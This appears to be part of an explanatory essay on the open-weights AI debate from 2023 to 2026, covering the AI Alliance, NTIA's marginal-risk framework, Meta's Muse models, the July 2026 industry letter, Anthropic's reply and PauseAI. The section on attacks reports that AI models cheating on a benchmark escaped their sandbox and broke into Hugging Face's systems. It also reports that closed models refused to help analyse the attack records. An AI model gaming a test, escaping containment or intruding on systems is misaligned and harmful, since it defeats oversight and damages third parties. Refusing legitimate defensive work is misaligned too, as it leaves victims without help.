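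Other critics were more concerned with safety than with who profited. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, thought open source was excellent in many fields but that AI was different, and that even existing models could increase election disinformation. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a group long critical of social media companies, called it "completely irresponsible" to release such models while there were no guardrails. Fortune (2023) reported a different complaint, that many supposedly open systems were not very open and that the word had become a marketing device. Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* questioned Meta's and IBM's claim to the moral high ground by pointing to lay-offs and the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. That is a fair criticism of the two companies but has little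 to do with model weights, and the article conceded that they might be right about their rivals' secrecy.

### What the Alliance did, 2024 to 2026

By December 2024 the AI Alliance had more than 140 member organisations in 23 countries. IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026) reported 195 members in 29 countries in February 2026. By summer 2026 the total had passed 200.

The Alliance's first working groups, in early 2024, dealt with safety tools and policy. It reported 93 active projects at the end of that year, but this included "affiliated" ones that members ran themselves, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs. Much of the joint work consisted of guides, catalogues, ways of testing AI systems and a scheme for recording where training data comes from. The Alliance also produced SemiKong, a model trained on data from the semiconductor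 industry. The safety tools help developers who already want their products to be safe, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install the filter, so the work largely does not address the protesters' objection.

The Alliance was more direct on policy. It sent comments on open weights to the US Commerce Department and opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models. It generally held that lawmakers should not make a model's developer responsible for managing the risks of everything others build with it, because the risk depends on the use. Elmore had demanded nearly the opposite, that Meta take responsibility for the harms its AIs cause. The Alliance's view is sensible when a bank builds a chatbot on Llama, because the bank can be held responsible for it. But if an anonymous user strips out the safeguards, the developer may be the only party a court can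 reach.

Gil had said at the launch that the group might set up an outside non-profit. In June 2025 it created two. The AI Alliance (2025) announced that one would be a charity for research and education and the other a trade association for advocacy and industry standards, and that Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta would co-chair both boards. Meta's seats seem to have stayed empty. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed both as "To be announced", and by August it had removed them. Annunziata then chaired the charity and was the only person on the association's board. By November the page no longer listed him either, so it showed nobody on the association's board and nobody from IBM or Meta on the charity's. The Alliance gave no reason. IBM had not withdrawn, since it was still hosting events with the Alliance in October, and both companies were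 listed as members in July.

The 2025 announcement called the charity a registered 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, but in November 2026 the footer of the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page said that the charity's application for recognition was still pending.

The trade association charges companies for membership and spends the money on advocacy, including some lobbying. In July 2026 the AI Alliance told prospective members that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and called regulation that might block open-source models a major threat. It planned a public campaign and briefings for Congress. Its help page describes the association as promoting "our common business interests". This is not improper, but it makes LeCun's complaint about corporate lobbying harder to direct at only one side. The sides had also changed by then. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI,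 all absent in 2023, joined Meta in the July letter for open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

LeCun had left Meta to co-found a start-up, AMI Labs, and in April 2026 he became the Alliance's chief science adviser. His main task was *Project Tapestry*, the Alliance's plan for institutions in different countries to train one model together. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends only the updated weights to be merged with the others, so the data never moves. A first trial, which ended on 1 September, linked sites in India, Australia and the United States. The trial worked, but halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse, and the Indian site had so much more computing power and network capacity than the Australian one that it finished early and took in only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Further training on culturally specific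 material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

The organisers planned a first small base model for the end of 2026 and an attempt at a leading one no earlier than the summer of 2027, if they could find the money and computing power. So almost three years after its launch, the Alliance had yet to train a general-purpose model. LeCun wrote that the project was needed because a few companies still made the decisions behind open-weight models, even though the models were now everywhere: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." The GovAI researchers had made a similar point in 2023, when they doubted that releasing weights would do much to spread power.

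## What became of both campaigns, 2024 to 2026

President Biden's executive order had left the question of open weights to the Commerce Department. In February 2024 its telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked the public what the government should do about powerful models that anyone can download, and it received 332 comments.

### The 2024 consultation and marginal risk

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington civil liberties group, organised a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, two days before the deadline. In *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), 23 organisations and 24 academics asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. For disinformation, for example, this would mean comparing open models with closed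 image generators such as DALL-E 3, and with Photoshop.

This was much more specific than the 2023 statement, though some people, including Narayanan, Schneier and Pineau, signed both. The signatories admitted that openness may sometimes make risks worse, but they preferred enforcing the law against particular harms, such as civil rights violations, over restricting publication. They also warned that courts might treat export controls on weights as a limit on free speech, as some had treated those on encryption code. On its blog, Mozilla more bluntly accused the companies that kept their models closed of a "clear agenda" to stifle competition.

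NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on 30 July, a risk had to meet three conditions to count as marginal:

- It is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above what the weights already in circulation allow.

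The last condition is realistic, since a new rule can do little about copies already released. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could slowly make a dangerous ability available to everyone without any one of them adding much. NTIA recognized part of this problem and cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

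NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It thought the added risk from hacking was unclear. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a future need for them. It therefore recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, keep collecting evidence, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and be ready to limit access if the risks grew.

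Mozilla got most of what it wanted. But NTIA also wrote that nobody can feasibly reverse a release, and that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. Elmore had said much the same outside Meta. NTIA's answer was to watch the leading closed models for early warning, because open models tend to reach the same level within months or years. That seems reasonable if somebody acts on the warning before open models catch up.

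### Meta closes a model and opens the next

LeCun, Meta's best-known defender of openness, decided to leave in late 2025 after 12 years at the company. *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (Olson, 2025) attributed the split to a disagreement over research strategy. LeCun thought the large companies were pursuing the wrong breakthrough, while Zuckerberg was in a hurry to match OpenAI.

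On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release the weights. It offered API access only to selected partners, which made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Meta hoped to make later versions open, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quoted Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

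Fear of what the model could do probably doesn't explain the April decision. According to Quartz, an unnamed Meta executive conceded that the model lagged behind rival products in some areas, including coding. Meta was also considering paid subscriptions and planned to spend at least $115 billion on capital projects that year, so it had an obvious financial motive to keep the model closed. It did mention security later, when discussing a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it also kept closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads the lab, cited both security and performance.

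By then Meta had partly reversed course. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without Llama 2's restrictions on large competitors and particular uses. The same day Fortune (2026) reported on an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He presented open American models as the way to challenge Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

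Meta announced the larger release on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the largest Llama 2. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training and judged that it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. The risk assessment matters more than the safety training, which people can remove once they have the weights, but Meta both set the thresholds and judged whether the model met them.

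Nobody appears to credit the protesters with Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed. Meta probably did not accept the argument about irreversible proliferation, since it published a powerful model from the same family six months later. By the autumn, its policy was to keep its best model proprietary and give away the next best. LeCun had told the Senate in 2023 that some models should be open and others proprietary, and Meta's policy was closer to that than to anything Elmore asked for.

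### The letter of 24 July 2026

Zuckerberg's essay followed a much larger campaign for open weights. In mid-July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors were alarmed, and officials in Washington discussed a crackdown on Chinese AI. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

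A week after Kimi K3 appeared, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Meta, IBM and Mozilla, as well as Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that they mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. They wrote instead about American competitiveness, cheaper AI for ordinary businesses, and customers' freedom to change supplier.

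The letter differs from the statement that Mozilla hosted in 2023 in several ways:

| | Statement of October 2023 | Letter of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | Mostly individuals, 1,821 by late 2025 | Companies and other organisations, 273 by August |
| Misuse | Possible with open models, but also with proprietary ones | Open weights carry "real and distinct risks" |
| Control after release | Not discussed | The developer has none, and altered copies are hard to trace |
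| Closed models | Not the only path to safety | "Not inherently safe", and a single point of failure |
| Requests to government | Avoid the wrong kind of regulation | Help pay for computing and training resources, avoid "premature restrictions", do not treat all distillation as theft |

The admission about control is the most important change. The signatories, who included Meta and Mozilla, wrote, "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control." The protesters on Howard Street had made the same point as the first step in their argument.

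They drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that defenders need comparably strong models to find weaknesses and prepare for attacks because attackers already use advanced AI. This is a better argument than the analogy with open-source software, which they also repeated, because it can hold even if nobody can take back released weights. But it requires defenders to act on what they learn before attackers do. A small hospital running old software may be less able to do that than a bank with a large security team.

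The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That demand is hard to reconcile with their admission, because such protections would come too late for the model that caused the harm.

Their defence of distillation probably pleased open-model developers, though it was somewhat at odds with the limits on distillation in Llama 2's licence. By April 2026 Meta was itself using distillation to learn from other companies' openly available models, a spokesperson told reporters.

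Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the first weekend. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. The later copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text and lists 273 signatories, including Amazon, Intel and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggested that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, whoever makes them. Income explains the support from Google and OpenAI less well, since both mostly sell access to closed models. But signing required little of them because, like the people who signed in 2023, they supported openness without promising to publish anything.

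### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's absence led some people, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about the dangers that worried him most. Such a ban would probably not apply to terrorists, and if the Chinese government secretly trained a model for its army, that danger would not depend on what anyone else had published. He wanted tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. The letter's signatories were willing to have the law address such distillation where it was unlawful.

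To address misuse, Amodei proposed compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, meaning the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. He accepted that open weights may be riskier, but wanted to use tests to measure by how much. He also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and hoped that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons.

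He rejected the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. The signatories had taken most of their examples from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw the same day. Testing can only partly settle this disagreement, because it can show what a model can do but not how fast a health service can make and distribute a vaccine.

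Amodei's position is close to what the GovAI researchers recommended in 2023, and it has a similar gap. He did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. If its developer may not publish it, his position would in practice ban some open models, though not open models as a category.

In August, Scott Alexander discussed Anthropic's statement in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He called it ambiguous because it supported only models without dangerous capabilities, and the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

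### What PauseAI campaigned for

The protest movement had meanwhile grown and largely stopped talking about weights. Early in 2026 PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak crowd at about 300, roughly twelve times the number at Howard Street, and called the march the biggest AI protest Britain had seen.

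Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the marchers that people with concerns as different as human extinction, autonomous weapons, artists' livelihoods and data centres' water use had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children. Weights do not come up in Transformer's account, even at that stop. Elmore had also chosen to leave weights out of her own events in late 2023, when she found a pause easier to explain.

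One march is limited evidence about a whole movement, but Alexander had a similar impression. He wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights and that he knew of none that made the issue a centrepiece of its activism, though he asked readers to tell him if he had missed one. Alexander belongs to the AI safety community and knows it well, but he was also defending it, because some supporters of open weights suspected it was behind the talk of a ban.

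His remark is about priorities and does not imply that safety groups approve of open weights. He acknowledged that a few groups had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but he thought they regarded this as collateral damage and did not campaign for it.

Alexander also said he would rather leave the matter alone, because the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly after one. He thought criminals who used open models for hacking, or for a small biological attack, would frighten governments into acting before anything worse happened. A superintelligent AI would try to avoid giving such a warning, so he wanted campaigners to save their influence for that danger. He also expected the best closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would leave some time to prepare.

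Alexander shares many of Elmore's fears, and his objection to what she did in 2023 is serious. It holds only if the first disaster is small. He conceded that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no minor attack before a major one became possible. He did not discuss the copies that people would still have after a ban.

### Attacks at Hugging Face and in South Korea

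An incident in July 2026 gave supporters of openness a good example. During a test, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The commercial closed models that Hugging Face first used to analyse the records of the attack refused for security reasons, according to Axios. The company used open models on its own machines instead.

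Keeping weights private had not prevented the attack, since the models that did the damage were closed. Closed models' safeguards also hindered the defense, and the victim got help from open models. OpenAI and its rivals could reduce such refusals without publishing their weights, for instance by giving vetted security teams a version that will examine malicious code. With an open model, though, a victim need not wait for anyone's approval during an emergency.

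The protesters' side could point to attacks in South Korea, where someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. In the foreword to a November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee on China, the committees' chairmen cited public accounts that the attacker had used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The tool's ordinary purpose is penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems to find weak points.

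If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have switched it off, which is the risk Elmore described. But the break-ins alone do not establish a marginal risk in NTIA's sense, which also depends on whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model or older tools. After July, nobody could say that closed models were incapable of such break-ins.

The chairmen had stronger evidence about what open models could now do. An American developer, which they did not name, reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen added that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

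The report comes from an American developer that competes with Zhipu, so it deserves some caution. But *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that the British government's AI Security Institute had made a similar estimate in July, putting the leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The protesters' 2023 forecast that dangerous abilities would reach open models was right, at least for hacking.

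### American policy at the end of 2026

This has not led the United States to restrict open weights in general. As of early December 2026, an American company could still publish a model without asking the federal government first. Policymakers in Washington had shifted their attention to where a model comes from.

In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Republican House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar took the same approach in their report of 20 November. Their committees had spent seven months studying why American businesses were adopting Chinese models, and had questioned Airbnb, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and DoorDash, which had signed the July letter. They found that businesses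 chose the models mostly because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

The chairmen compared these models to Huawei telephone equipment, which American networks had bought because it was cheap. Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. They thought a model would be harder to remove, since people can download it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also warned that licence terms were changing. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, much as Meta's Llama 2 licence did.

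The committees' report makes 12 recommendations. According to the summary in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the government should launch an American open-weight initiative, bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and test Chinese models systematically. The committees said in the announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), that they had examined whether American strategy left companies to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones.

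A bar on federal contractors may well protect government systems from hidden flaws in Chinese models, but it would not have stopped the attacker in South Korea. Amodei had made the same point in July about bans on business use. If the government succeeds in producing a competitive American open model, people will be able to remove its safeguards too.
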